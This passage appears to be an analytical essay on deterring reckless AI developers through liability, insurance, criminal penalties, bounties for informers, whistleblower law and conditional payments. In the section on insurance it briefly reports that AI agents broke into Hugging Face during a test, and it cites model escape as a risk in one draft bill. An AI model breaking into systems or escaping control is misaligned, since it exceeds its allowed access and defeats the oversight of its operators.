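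Liability would still not cover some harms. A developer could work in a country that does not enforce American judgments, or a government could nationalise it. Weil also considers a company that publishes a model Chinese laboratories learn from, which leads an American rival to rush and release something dangerous. No court would hold the first company liable. Earlier sections described how developers can make each other more reckless in this way.

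### Insurance and bonds

Insurance could make a firm pay for a risk larger than its assets, because a premium is much smaller than the harm it covers. Judgment-proof firms seldom want it. If someone with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. So a government that wants these firms insured has to require it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person is more likely to give up an activity that is not worth the risk. The person also gains more from being careful, because lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point takes $500 off the premium,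 compared with a saving of $100 without insurance.

Requiring full insurance cover would change what the firm with $10 billion does. At a 1% risk of a $1 trillion harm, a fair premium would be $10 billion, which is everything the firm owns. If it first spent $2.8 billion on safety, the risk would fall to 0.14% and the premium to about $1.4 billion. Safety and insurance would then cost about $4.2 billion in total, and the firm would go ahead only if the project was worth more than that. Without the requirement, it would spend nothing on safety and accept any project worth more than $0.1 billion.

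This assumes that the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it cannot, careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, since a firm with its own money at risk has some reason to be careful.

The example also assumes that an insurer could pay out $1 trillion. An insurer with $100 billion would be judgment-proof too, and since it could lose only $100 billion, it could offer the cover for about a tenth of the fair price. Weil calls such catastrophes uninsurable for this reason. Under his plan, insurers would cover damages for near misses, which they can pay, and the required cover would rise as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. He rejects the approach of America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which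 limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to insure up to the limit. The public bears any loss above such a limit, so even a rich company has the same incentives as a judgment-proof one.

A developer with no assets cannot pay the insurance premium or post a bond, a sum deposited in advance that it would forfeit if it caused harm. It might persuade an investor to lend it the money, and the investor would then have reason to check its safety. If nobody will lend, the developer may not legally proceed, so the insurance rule is in effect a licensing requirement. Weil describes the rule in similar terms, writing that a company cannot deploy its system if it can neither convince an insurer nor find investors to put up enough capital.

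The licence may exclude too many developers. Shavell notes that some people cannot afford the insurance premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks, because they will receive the benefit only later. A startup with a safe and valuable product could be in this position. This is one reason the best level of required cover may be lower than the full harm.

A requirement to carry insurance may stop nobody, because a developer that ignores it has no more to lose than before. The rule deters such a developer only if someone is likely to find and stop it. When Shavell wrote in 1986, most American states required drivers to carry insurance, yet some, including New York, also required cover against uninsured drivers. An uninsured AI developer could do far more harm than an uninsured driver, and just one might cause the catastrophe that the scheme was meant to prevent. The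 government could pay informers to report uninsured developers, as in the fine-insured bounty, but it would still have to shut the projects down. It would also have to act before deployment, since a rule that applied only from then would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### The law at the end of 2026

American law contains little of this so far. Victims of an AI system generally have to prove negligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Incident reports make near misses easier to discover, but they don't change what a court can take from a company after its system causes harm.

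Several bills and drafts would go further. Around the end of September, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, even if they had taken all reasonable care, and impose a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that neither house has passed it and that it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 19 October. The bill's strict liability covers users, but most victims of a catastrophe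 would never have used the system.

Anthropic's draft bill relies on prevention instead of damages. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and registered outside evaluators would review them. The US Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far did that much damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in the House with Jay Obernolte, would also let the government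 halt dangerous deployments.

The framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most developers of that size have a lot to lose. A small developer with no money would be exempt and also unable to pay damages, although it may lack the means to build anything as dangerous as a large developer could.

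Congress had passed none of these proposals by 30 November. Compulsory insurance for AI developers also remains an academic proposal. Harvard (2026) announced a February talk at which Weil would present the idea alongside strict liability and punitive damages. The outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft could give insurers some of the information they would need about how careful a developer is.

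### Prison and the problem of the maximum penalty

A bankrupt developer can still be imprisoned. Shavell suggested criminal penalties, especially imprisonment, for people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake, although he noted that such penalties are expensive for society.

Harsher penalties can give offenders less reason to avoid serious offences if they apply to small and large offences alike. Becker had argued that rare but very heavy penalties could deter crime cheaply. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) replied that offenders choose how serious a crime to commit as well as whether to commit one. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Deterring each further step is called marginal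 deterrence, and it requires the expected penalty to rise with the seriousness of the offence.

The state can deter more serious offences by pursuing offenders more persistently, even if the penalty stays the same. A government that has already threatened the longest possible sentence for training a forbidden model could still deter its release by making anyone who released it more likely to be caught. The problem of assurance also arises here because, as Stigler adds, convicting innocent people encourages crime by narrowing the difference between breaking the law and obeying it.

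### Evidence from California's three-strikes law

California came close to testing this in 1994, when it introduced very long sentences for repeat offenders. The first strike had to be a conviction for one of a broad list of offences, from burglary to murder, but after that any felony counted. A second strike doubled the sentence, and a third brought 25 years to life or three times the normal sentence, whichever was longer. An offender with two strikes therefore faced at least 25 years whether the next felony was a theft or a robbery.

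In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, Iyengar (2008) compared people with the same past crimes in different orders, using arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999. The order mattered because burglary could count as a first strike but theft could not. Someone convicted of theft and then burglary had one strike, while someone convicted of burglary and then theft had two. Iyengar measured how the difference between these groups changed when the law came in, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between, say, people who start with theft and people who start with burglary.

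| | Offenders facing a second strike | Offenders facing a third strike |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of reoffending within two years | −9 points (about a fifth) | −14 points (28%) |
| Change in the chance that a new crime was violent | +4 points | +9 to 10 points |
| Change in the chance that a new crime was outside California | +6 points | +8.5 points |

The law deterred many people, but those who reoffended were more likely to commit violent crimes, especially if they faced a third strike. Robbery became more common among them and burglary less common. The two crimes have the same aim, but robbery involves force.

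Another explanation is that the law mainly deterred non-violent offenders, leaving a larger share of violent ones. Iyengar could not fully separate this from a real switch to violence. She found some evidence of a switch, including more assaults and rapes that accompanied thefts and burglaries. Murder, which could still bring the harsher penalty of death, became less common among the new crimes. But an earlier comparison of states, which she cites, found that three-strikes laws were associated with more murders. Her working paper had not been peer-reviewed.

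Iyengar estimates that the law prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by deterring people and added about 21,000 by making the remaining crimes more serious, so it still reduced violence in California overall. It also shifted about 50,000 crimes to other states. The results support a limited version of Stigler's argument, in which flat penalties can deter many people while making the rest more dangerous. This tradeoff is worse for AI than for street crime, because one undeterred developer could do more harm than all the deterred ones would have done.

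### Leaving the developer a reason to stop

A developer that has already broken the rules faces Stigler's problem when it decides whether to continue. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a forbidden model. If it releases the model and nobody interferes, its payoff is 30. If the authorities catch it, they shut it down and imprison its directors, and its payoff is −60. How high the chance of being caught must be to make it stop depends on how it expects the authorities to treat it if it turns itself in.

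| Value of stopping and reporting the model | Chance of being caught needed to make it stop |
|---|---|
| −60 (the same penalty) | 1 |
| −30 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.22 |

Making the penalty harsher does not help if it is the same whether or not the developer stops, because the value of stopping falls too. The authorities have to leave a developer that stops with something, but less than it had before the project. If its situation was worth 20 before the project and stopping restored all of it, the developer could start, see how the project went and give up without losing anything. If stopping left it with 10, it would lose something by having started and still have good reason to stop.

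Damages can create the same trap without any criminal law, and near-miss liability could do so by design. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and a court orders it to pay $12 billion after a near miss. If it stops work, its owners are left with nothing. Releasing a dangerous new model has a 20% chance of bringing in $30 billion, enough to pay the damages and leave the owners $28 billion, and an 80% chance of destroying whatever the company has left. The release has an expected value of $5.6 billion to the owners, so a penalty meant to make the company careful gives it a reason to release the model.

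If the victims accepted $4 billion on condition that the company abandoned the model, the owners would keep $6 billion and prefer that to releasing it. The victims would do better too, since the gamble would bring them only $2.4 billion on average. But they would do better still if the court could reliably prevent the release, because they could then collect the whole $10 billion.

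## Deterring the people a developer depends on

A developer that no fine or prison sentence can deter still needs engineers, money, chips and a government that leaves it alone. The people who supply these things may have much more to lose than the developer, so threatening them could stop the project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that nobody can robustly deter non-state actors such as terrorists, and that governments should keep dangerous AI out of their hands instead. The first claim is plausible for a fanatical or desperate leader, but less plausible for the people the leader relies on. The table uses invented values to apply the decision rule to four people involved in the same forbidden project.

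| Person | Value of refusing | Value of taking part if nobody interferes | Value after punishment | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of a bankrupt company | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer who could easily work elsewhere | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Investor | 80 | 85 | 40 | 0.11 |
| Chip dealer with a large legal business | 100 | 102 | 20 | 0.02 |

The dealer gains very little from one more sale and could lose the licence its whole business depends on, so even a small chance of punishment is enough to deter the dealer.

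### Parts of a group with different stakes

After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency asked the think tank RAND how to deter terrorists. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) answered that it was a mistake to treat al-Qaida as a single actor. They divided it into leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, financiers and suppliers, supportive governments, sympathetic populations and preachers. Osama bin Laden might feel he had nothing to lose, but some of his financiers had wealth, families and prestige to lose.

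Davis and Jenkins did not think threats alone would be enough. They called the concept of deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, and recommended measures ranging from inducements to military force. They also noted that people willing to die for a cause still dislike dying in a failed attack. A reckless AI developer with no fear of prison might likewise drop a project if its best engineers kept leaving.

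In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) are more optimistic about deterrence. They answer three common objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they care too much about their goals to fear punishment, and that nobody can find them. Terrorist groups usually choose methods that suit their aims, so costs and benefits influence them. With enough resources, states can also find some of a group's members and supporters, and they can obstruct the group's political aims even when they cannot find the group.

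Their most useful suggestion for AI is to threaten punishment early. The September 2001 attackers began planning and recruiting in Hamburg in 1996, and spent years arranging money, visas and flying lessons. At the start of such a project success is uncertain, so a weaker threat can deter people from joining. Suppose a developer's status quo is worth 5, success is worth 100, and failure and punishment are each worth 0. If the developer sees a 0.1 chance of success at the outset, a 0.5 chance of punishment is enough to deter them. Once the model is nearly finished and the chance of success is 0.9, the chance of punishment has to be about 0.94.

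But early steps are harder to detect, as Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge. An order for a few chips looks like any other order. A law could reduce this problem by requiring chip sellers and cloud computing companies to report customers whose purchases reach a certain size.

### A rebel army that stopped helping al-Qaida

Trager and Zagorcheva test their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel army that sought self-government for Muslims in the southern Philippines. It had opened its training camps to foreign fighters at bin Laden's request and had worked with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian terrorist group. Force had not defeated the MILF, which fought on after the Philippine army overran its main base in 2000. But its cause was local, and a worldwide war against the United States was not central to it.

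After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened that cause. The United States considered adding the MILF to its list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted the group's fundraising abroad. The American ambassador warned that the rebels' region would lose $30 million in aid unless they cut their links to Jemaah Islamiah. The Philippine government kept negotiating over autonomy, so the MILF had something to gain by complying. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence for operations against a kidnapping gang and Abu Sayyaf, a smaller armed group.

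The two governments used force against Abu Sayyaf itself. In 2002 an operation with about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups differed in more than how governments treated them. Abu Sayyaf was much smaller and seems to have been mainly interested in ransom money. Peace talks with the MILF had also begun before 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about why the talks later improved. They are more confident that the threats changed the MILF's dealings with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. Yet newspapers reported the ambassador's warning in October 2003, 11 months after the MILF's promise, which suggests the MILF had not cut all its links by then.

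The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014. In September 2026 the region elected its first parliament, and the MILF-backed party won 30 of the 80 seats, according to the Daily Tribune's *MILF peace deal awaits Marcos-Murad meeting* (2026). Independent monitors called the election a direct result of the agreement, but also expressed concern about killings before and during the vote (SunStar, *First parliamentary elections in Bangsamoro are big achievement*, 2026).

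About 14,000 fighters have not gone through the final phase of disarmament. The MILF postponed this phase in 2025 over concerns about the economic support it had been promised, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026). Each side is holding something back until the other keeps its promises.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to the MILF is a supplier or host rather than a reckless developer. A cloud company that rents computers to a dangerous project has its own business to protect, much as the MILF had its own cause. It has the most reason to refuse such projects if the authorities punish only the companies that help them. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that using force against every group gives the groups a reason to cooperate with each other, and indiscriminate penalties could have the same effect on suppliers.

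### When a developer can find another supplier

Deterring one supplier does little if another takes its place. Trager and Zagorcheva make this point about individual terrorists, whose arrest weakens a group only if the group is short of people who can do the same work. Suppose ten dealers could sell a developer the chips it needs, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 35%, so the developer will probably find a seller.

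The odds change if dealers report suspicious customers. Suppose each dealer has a 10% chance of selling to the developer, a 10% chance of reporting it and an 80% chance of refusing and saying nothing. A developer that keeps asking then has a 50% chance of being reported before it finds a seller. If the chance of a report rises to 30% and the chance of a sale stays at 10%, that figure rises to 75%.

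An authority with few investigators could use another of Trager and Zagorcheva's ideas and threaten to concentrate on whoever behaves worst. If it announced that it would investigate the cloud company with the weakest checks on customers, every company would have a reason to avoid being the weakest. Trager and Zagorcheva expect this to work on terrorist groups because such groups would not trust each other enough to coordinate. Cloud companies might find it easier to agree on equally weak checks, so the authority would also need a minimum standard.

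### How fine-insured bounties work

Employees are the people most likely to know what a developer is doing. A fine-insured bounty rewards them for reporting it. The idea comes from Hanson, in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, which proposes replacing most police work, public prosecution and prison with a system of private incentives:

1. The law sets a fine and a bounty for each crime.
2. Everyone has to buy insurance that covers fines up to a high limit, at least a few million dollars.
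3. Anyone can act as a bounty hunter, which means gathering evidence and bringing a case at their own expense.
4. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine and the hunter receives the bounty.
5. Insurers try to avoid paying fines, so they charge risky clients more or make them accept monitoring and limits on what they do.

Being uninsured might be the only crime that needed an official punishment other than a fine. Hanson's main aim is to stop the police from protecting their friends and each other. Bounty hunters would compete and could collect bounties for exposing each other, so it would be hard to hide a crime by bribing one of them.

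Supporters began applying the scheme to AI in 2022. They argue that it is hard to develop a powerful system without colleagues noticing. An insurer could also act on suspicion well short of proof. Someone who buys large numbers of AI chips might pay more for cover against AI fines, just as a driver who runs red lights pays more for car insurance.

The bounty also gives members of a project a reason to betray each other. Suppose ten people work on a forbidden model, each is fined $1 million, and whoever reports the project receives all the fines. A member who reports it gets their own fine back and gains $9 million from the other nine, while anyone who waits until a colleague reports it loses $1 million.

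Even a much smaller reward could break up the group. Suppose a member who reports the project gains $1 million overall, while a member who stays silent gains $2 million if nobody talks and loses $1 million if somebody does. Reporting then pays better if the chance that somebody else will talk is more than one in three. In a team of ten, the chance reaches that level when each of the other nine has about a 4.4% chance of talking. In a team of 100, about 0.4% for each colleague is enough. Suspicion can therefore spread until people report a project mainly because they expect others to do so.

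### How large the fine should be

Hanson's rule sets the fine at the expected harm to society divided by the probability of catching the offender. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the scheme for AI and other catastrophic risks, applies this rule in *How large should an extinction bounty be?*. It values a human life at $10 million and counts 8.2 billion people, so an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected harm of $82 billion, without counting future generations. With a 50% chance of catching the offender, the fine would be $164 billion.

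No individual and few companies could pay that. Extinction Bounties argues that they would not need to, because a fine of $1 million would deter most capable people from a career in forbidden research. To stop a rich company from treating the fine as a cost of doing business, bounty hunters could claim it again if the work continued, perhaps for each person every day. A company with 100 staff would then owe $100 million a day, which would use up $10 billion in 100 days.

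### The chance that somebody talks

A project's exposure depends on how many people know about it. If n people each have a probability p of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that everybody stays silent.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 41% |
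| 20 | 2% | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

A modest reward for reporting can greatly increase the chance that someone reports a large project. If it raised each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one report from a team of 100 would rise from 63% to 95%. For a team of five, it would rise only from 5% to 14%.

The chance d that someone stops the project and punishes the developer depends only partly on exposure. In the earlier example, deterring a developer with a status quo worth 5 required a 0.83 chance of punishment. If every report led to punishment, 59 people who each had a 3% chance of reporting would be enough. If the government acted on only half the reports, no number of informers could raise d above 0.5. Informers could still help the authorities stop a developer that no threat would deter.

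Assuming independence can greatly overstate the chance of a report. Suppose a project is equally likely to have a loyal team, in which nobody would talk, or a divided one, in which each member has a 6% chance of talking. Each person's average chance is still 3%, but with 100 people the chance of a report is only about 50%, because the loyal team never produces one. A sect or a group of close friends may be like the loyal team, since its members share the beliefs that keep them silent.

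A leader can also limit how many people know. Most of the staff might believe they were training an ordinary model, so only the few who knew otherwise would count towards n. A project might also need fewer people if AI systems took over more of the research. At p = 3%, cutting a team from 100 people to 20 would lower its exposure from 95% to 46%.

Even a small group is more likely to be reported the longer its project runs. If five people each have a 3% chance of reporting the project in any one year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is about 47%. A small group is therefore most likely to keep its project secret if it can finish quickly.

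### Developers who cannot pay

*What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, from Extinction Bounties, proposes jail for offenders who still owe money after losing their job and house. It suggests they might work off the debt remotely from prison. Hanson would make insurance compulsory, but Extinction Bounties is undecided, partly because most people will never come close to committing such an offence. It expects the threat of jail to work because smart, conscientious people with jobs "generally have a lot to lose".

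Extinction Bounties focuses mainly on deterring smart people with plenty of money. That probably describes most AI researchers, but it leaves out the hardest case, a developer with nothing to lose. Someone who owns nothing and already considers their life worthless may not fear losing a house or going to prison.

The bounty has a related weakness. If it comes out of the offender's fine, and the offender has neither money nor insurance, the fine does not deter the developer and the informer receives nothing. Jailing the developer would still leave the informer unpaid. A government could instead pay the bounty from public funds, or from a levy on large AI companies, and try to recover the money afterwards.

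If the reward is guaranteed, people with little to lose could be easier to recruit as informers. An engineer at a failing startup, with worthless shares and unpaid wages, might be glad of $1 million. An engineer with $5 million of shares in a successful laboratory would lose money by accepting the same reward if informing made the shares worthless. Fines are less effective at deterring employees who are close to ruin than comfortable ones, but rewards may work better on them.

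### Existing rewards and AI whistleblower law

The United States already pays informers in other fields. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. By the end of its 2024 financial year, it had awarded more than $2 billion. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30% of what they recover. Extinction Bounties presents both laws as precedents.

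The payments show that some people will report their employers, but not that rewards persuaded them to do so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) offers better evidence from frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards under the False Claims Act are more often available in health care because the government pays for so much of it. But the industries differ in other ways too, and the figures don't show whether rewards prevent fraud. Both programmes also take rewards from money that the government recovers, so they offer little for exposing a company with no money.

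AI law in the United States has concentrated on protecting informers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, but it does not offer a bounty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide, also without a bounty.

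Protection from retaliation helps an employee who wants to speak up but fears losing their job. It gives an employee who is content to stay silent no financial reason to speak, and it does not compensate one whose shares become worthless after the report. An anonymous channel inside the company is also of little use if the report is about the person who runs the company.

### False reports and entrapment

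Large rewards may tempt people to accuse the innocent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 laboratories are breaking the law and bounty hunters accuse all 1,000. If courts convict 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent, they will convict 9 guilty laboratories and about 10 innocent ones. A random accusation would then earn about $19,000 on average with a $1 million bounty, but about $1.9 million with a $100 million bounty. A high bounty therefore makes even random accusations worth bringing unless hunters must pay when they lose.

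Hanson would make hunters responsible for any harm they cause while pursuing suspects. That would discourage reckless accusations if the hunters could pay, so they would need insurance too. But he also suggests that his system might work with lower standards of proof and no juries, which would weaken assurance by making wrongful convictions more likely.

Some accusations would waste time without leading to a conviction. The SEC reported that two people submitted more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips it received in its 2024 financial year. An AI regulator with few technical experts could easily miss a serious warning among thousands of worthless ones.

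Bounties can also encourage the crimes they are meant to expose. In the example with ten people and fines of $1 million each, someone could start a forbidden project, recruit nine others and then collect $9 million by reporting them. Hanson warns that hunters may create crimes if bounties are far above fines, and that governments may do so if fines are far above bounties. Keeping the two close together would not prevent this scheme, because the bounty already equals the total fine. Under the False Claims Act, courts can reduce an informer's award if the informer planned and started the fraud. A similar rule for AI would discourage entrapment, but it would also give a genuine ringleader less reason to confess.

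### Countries that refuse and research that stops

A developer could move to a country without bounties, but its investors and suppliers might still have property in countries that have them, and its staff might want to visit or return to those countries. Some supporters welcome the possibility that a researcher could be reported while travelling abroad. But if the bounty were very large, people might lure or force researchers across a border to collect it, and the researchers' governments would probably retaliate.

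Suppliers in the host country may be out of reach as well, which leaves only its government to deter. Trager and Zagorcheva expect that powerful states can deter governments from supporting large terrorist attacks, because retaliation would probably match the scale of the attack. A government that believes an AI project is safe, or vital to its own survival, may be harder to deter than one that merely tolerates terrorists. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage such projects.

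Bounties could also discourage useful research. A law against advancing AI in general might cover a university that trains a model to study how it fails. If a safety researcher had a 0.1% yearly chance of being wrongly fined $1 million, insurance priced at the expected loss would cost $1,000 a year, which most employers could afford. If the fine were $100 million, it would cost $100,000 a year, and many would give up the work. A clear limit, such as a cap on computing power, would reduce the uncertainty, but developers could still do dangerous work below it.

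Even when the scheme frightens the right people, it may make the remaining project more dangerous. The engineers most likely to leave are those who fear the law or take the risk seriously, and some of them may have been the ones insisting on safety tests. If 80 of 100 engineers left, and the other 20 were so committed that each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that any of them would report it would fall to about 2%. The authorities would do better to question the 80 as they leave, while those engineers still know where the project is and what it needs next.

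## Giving developers something to lose

Losing engineers, investors and suppliers can cripple a reckless project, but it gives the developer itself no reason to prefer restraint. A positive incentive (a payment, share or other benefit conditional on restraint) can, by raising the value of the status quo (S).

Suppose a developer's status quo is worth 5. Its project has a 0.3 chance of success, which is worth 100, while failure and punishment are each worth 0. If there is a 0.5 chance that someone stops the project, going ahead is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the developer goes ahead. A court cannot deter it with a harsher punishment if it cannot push the developer's payoff below 0. But if a government offers a benefit worth at least 10, which the developer forfeits by going ahead, holding back is worth at least 15 and the developer has no reason to gamble.

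A benefit that the developer keeps whatever it does gives it no additional reason to hold back. An unconditional gift worth 10 would raise the value of holding back from 5 to 15, but it would also raise the value of going ahead from 15 to 25.

### What makes a benefit work

A government can withdraw a benefit only if it knows that the developer has broken the condition. A developer whose project goes undetected keeps the benefit as well as any winnings. The table shows how much larger the benefit therefore has to be to deter the developer in the example.

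| Chance of being caught | Benefit needed if going ahead always forfeits it | Benefit needed if only being caught forfeits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 220 |

A benefit that the developer loses only when caught deters it as much as a penalty of the same size. With a 0.05 chance of punishment, deterring this developer took a penalty that left it at −470, so a benefit would have to be worth 470. Unlike a penalty, the benefit is not limited by the punishment floor. For example, a government cannot take $1 million from someone who owns nothing, but it can promise them $1 million and withhold it if they are caught.

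The middle column is achievable if developers have to prove their restraint before each payment. For example, a company might have to let inspectors check each month how it had used its chips. A company secretly training a forbidden model would fail or refuse the inspection and lose the payment, even if nobody ever found the model.

The benefit also has to be large enough, which for a desperate actor may mean enough to end the desperation. In de Courson and Nettle's model, someone at −3 units who receives 2 is still below the threshold and has little more to lose than before. If they receive 4, they are above it, and losing the 4 would be a disaster.

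The developer also has to value the benefit. If a company owes $50 million and has no assets, a payment of $10 million goes to its creditors, and the directors who decide whether to continue the project gain nothing. Offering the directors salaries in another business might cost less and achieve more.

The developer has to believe the offer. If it sees only a 0.6 chance that the government will pay, the benefit in the example has to be worth about 17 instead of 10. The developer must also expect to lose the payments if it goes ahead. A government afraid of driving a developer to desperation might keep paying after a violation, and a developer that foresaw this would treat the benefit as unconditional.

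Finally, the developer has to receive the benefit over time, because once it has received everything, it has nothing left to forfeit. Suppose the government pays 2 a year for ten years and cannot reclaim earlier payments. At the start the developer has 20 to lose, twice the 10 needed to deter it. After six years it has only 8 to lose, and if its project is still as promising, it will start work. The payments have to continue for as long as the developer is tempted to start the project, or the largest payment has to come last.

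When an agreement is meant to expire, it matters when the payments to developers end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals to limit AI development envisage an end to the limits, because broad restrictions also delay AI's benefits. If the limits and the payments end together, a developer that waits can then proceed legally, which gives it another reason to wait. If the payments end first, they no longer give developers a reason to comply with the limits that still apply.

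### A promise to help the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of the race to build it would leave no time for safety. The charter left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

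The leading project would gain OpenAI's help and have one less competitor, and it would presumably lose both benefits if it stopped being careful. This arrangement addresses a real danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader cuts corners because a close rival might overtake it, and it would no longer have that reason if the rival stepped aside.

But the promise gives nothing to a desperate developer. A developer far behind would never qualify for help, and a reckless one near the front would not count as safety-conscious. If OpenAI were behind, it would have to give up the race and get nothing in return, so it would have no incentive to keep its word. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project deserved its help, and competitors rarely think highly of each other's values.

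It is unclear whether the promise still stands, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out the ideas that guide the company but did not repeat the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet two months later the charter was still on the company's website and still included the promise. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not explain the omission.

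OpenAI has more recently proposed a different approach. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared safety standards and says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Shared standards would give careful companies assurance, but they would not reward anyone for stopping.

Payments between companies may also be illegal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under America's main antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on their public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. If a public call to slow down can lead to a lawsuit, a contract that paid a rival to leave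 the market would be much riskier. Such an offer would probably have to come from a government, or with its permission.

### Sharing the profits with everyone

If a developer fears being left with nothing when someone else builds superintelligence, a promised share of the proceeds could reassure it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profits.

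| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company would donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion and 20% of anything above that, or about $488 billion in total. The commitment is cheap to make early because few companies will earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of doing so, the expected cost of making the promise in 2019 would have been about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

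The money would go to humanity broadly, and especially to people AI had harmed, for example by retraining those who had lost their jobs. People who keep their standard of living have a stake in the status quo, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to be less likely to react in ways that destabilise society. They also hope that sharing profits across borders would make states compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI. In the race models, this would lower enmity because the losers would be better off.

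However, the clause is a weak deterrent to any particular developer, because a recipient's share does not depend on restraint. A recipient who started a dangerous project that failed harmlessly would still receive the money. They would lose it only if the project caused a catastrophe or ruined the company paying them.

Each person's share would also be small, about $49 a year if 10 billion people divided $488 billion equally. That would matter a lot to the poorest people in the world, but very few of them could build advanced AI. It would not change the plans of a founder about to lose a company. The clause could have more effect if it paid governments that accepted limits on AI. A country of 50 million people would then have about $2.4 billion a year to lose.

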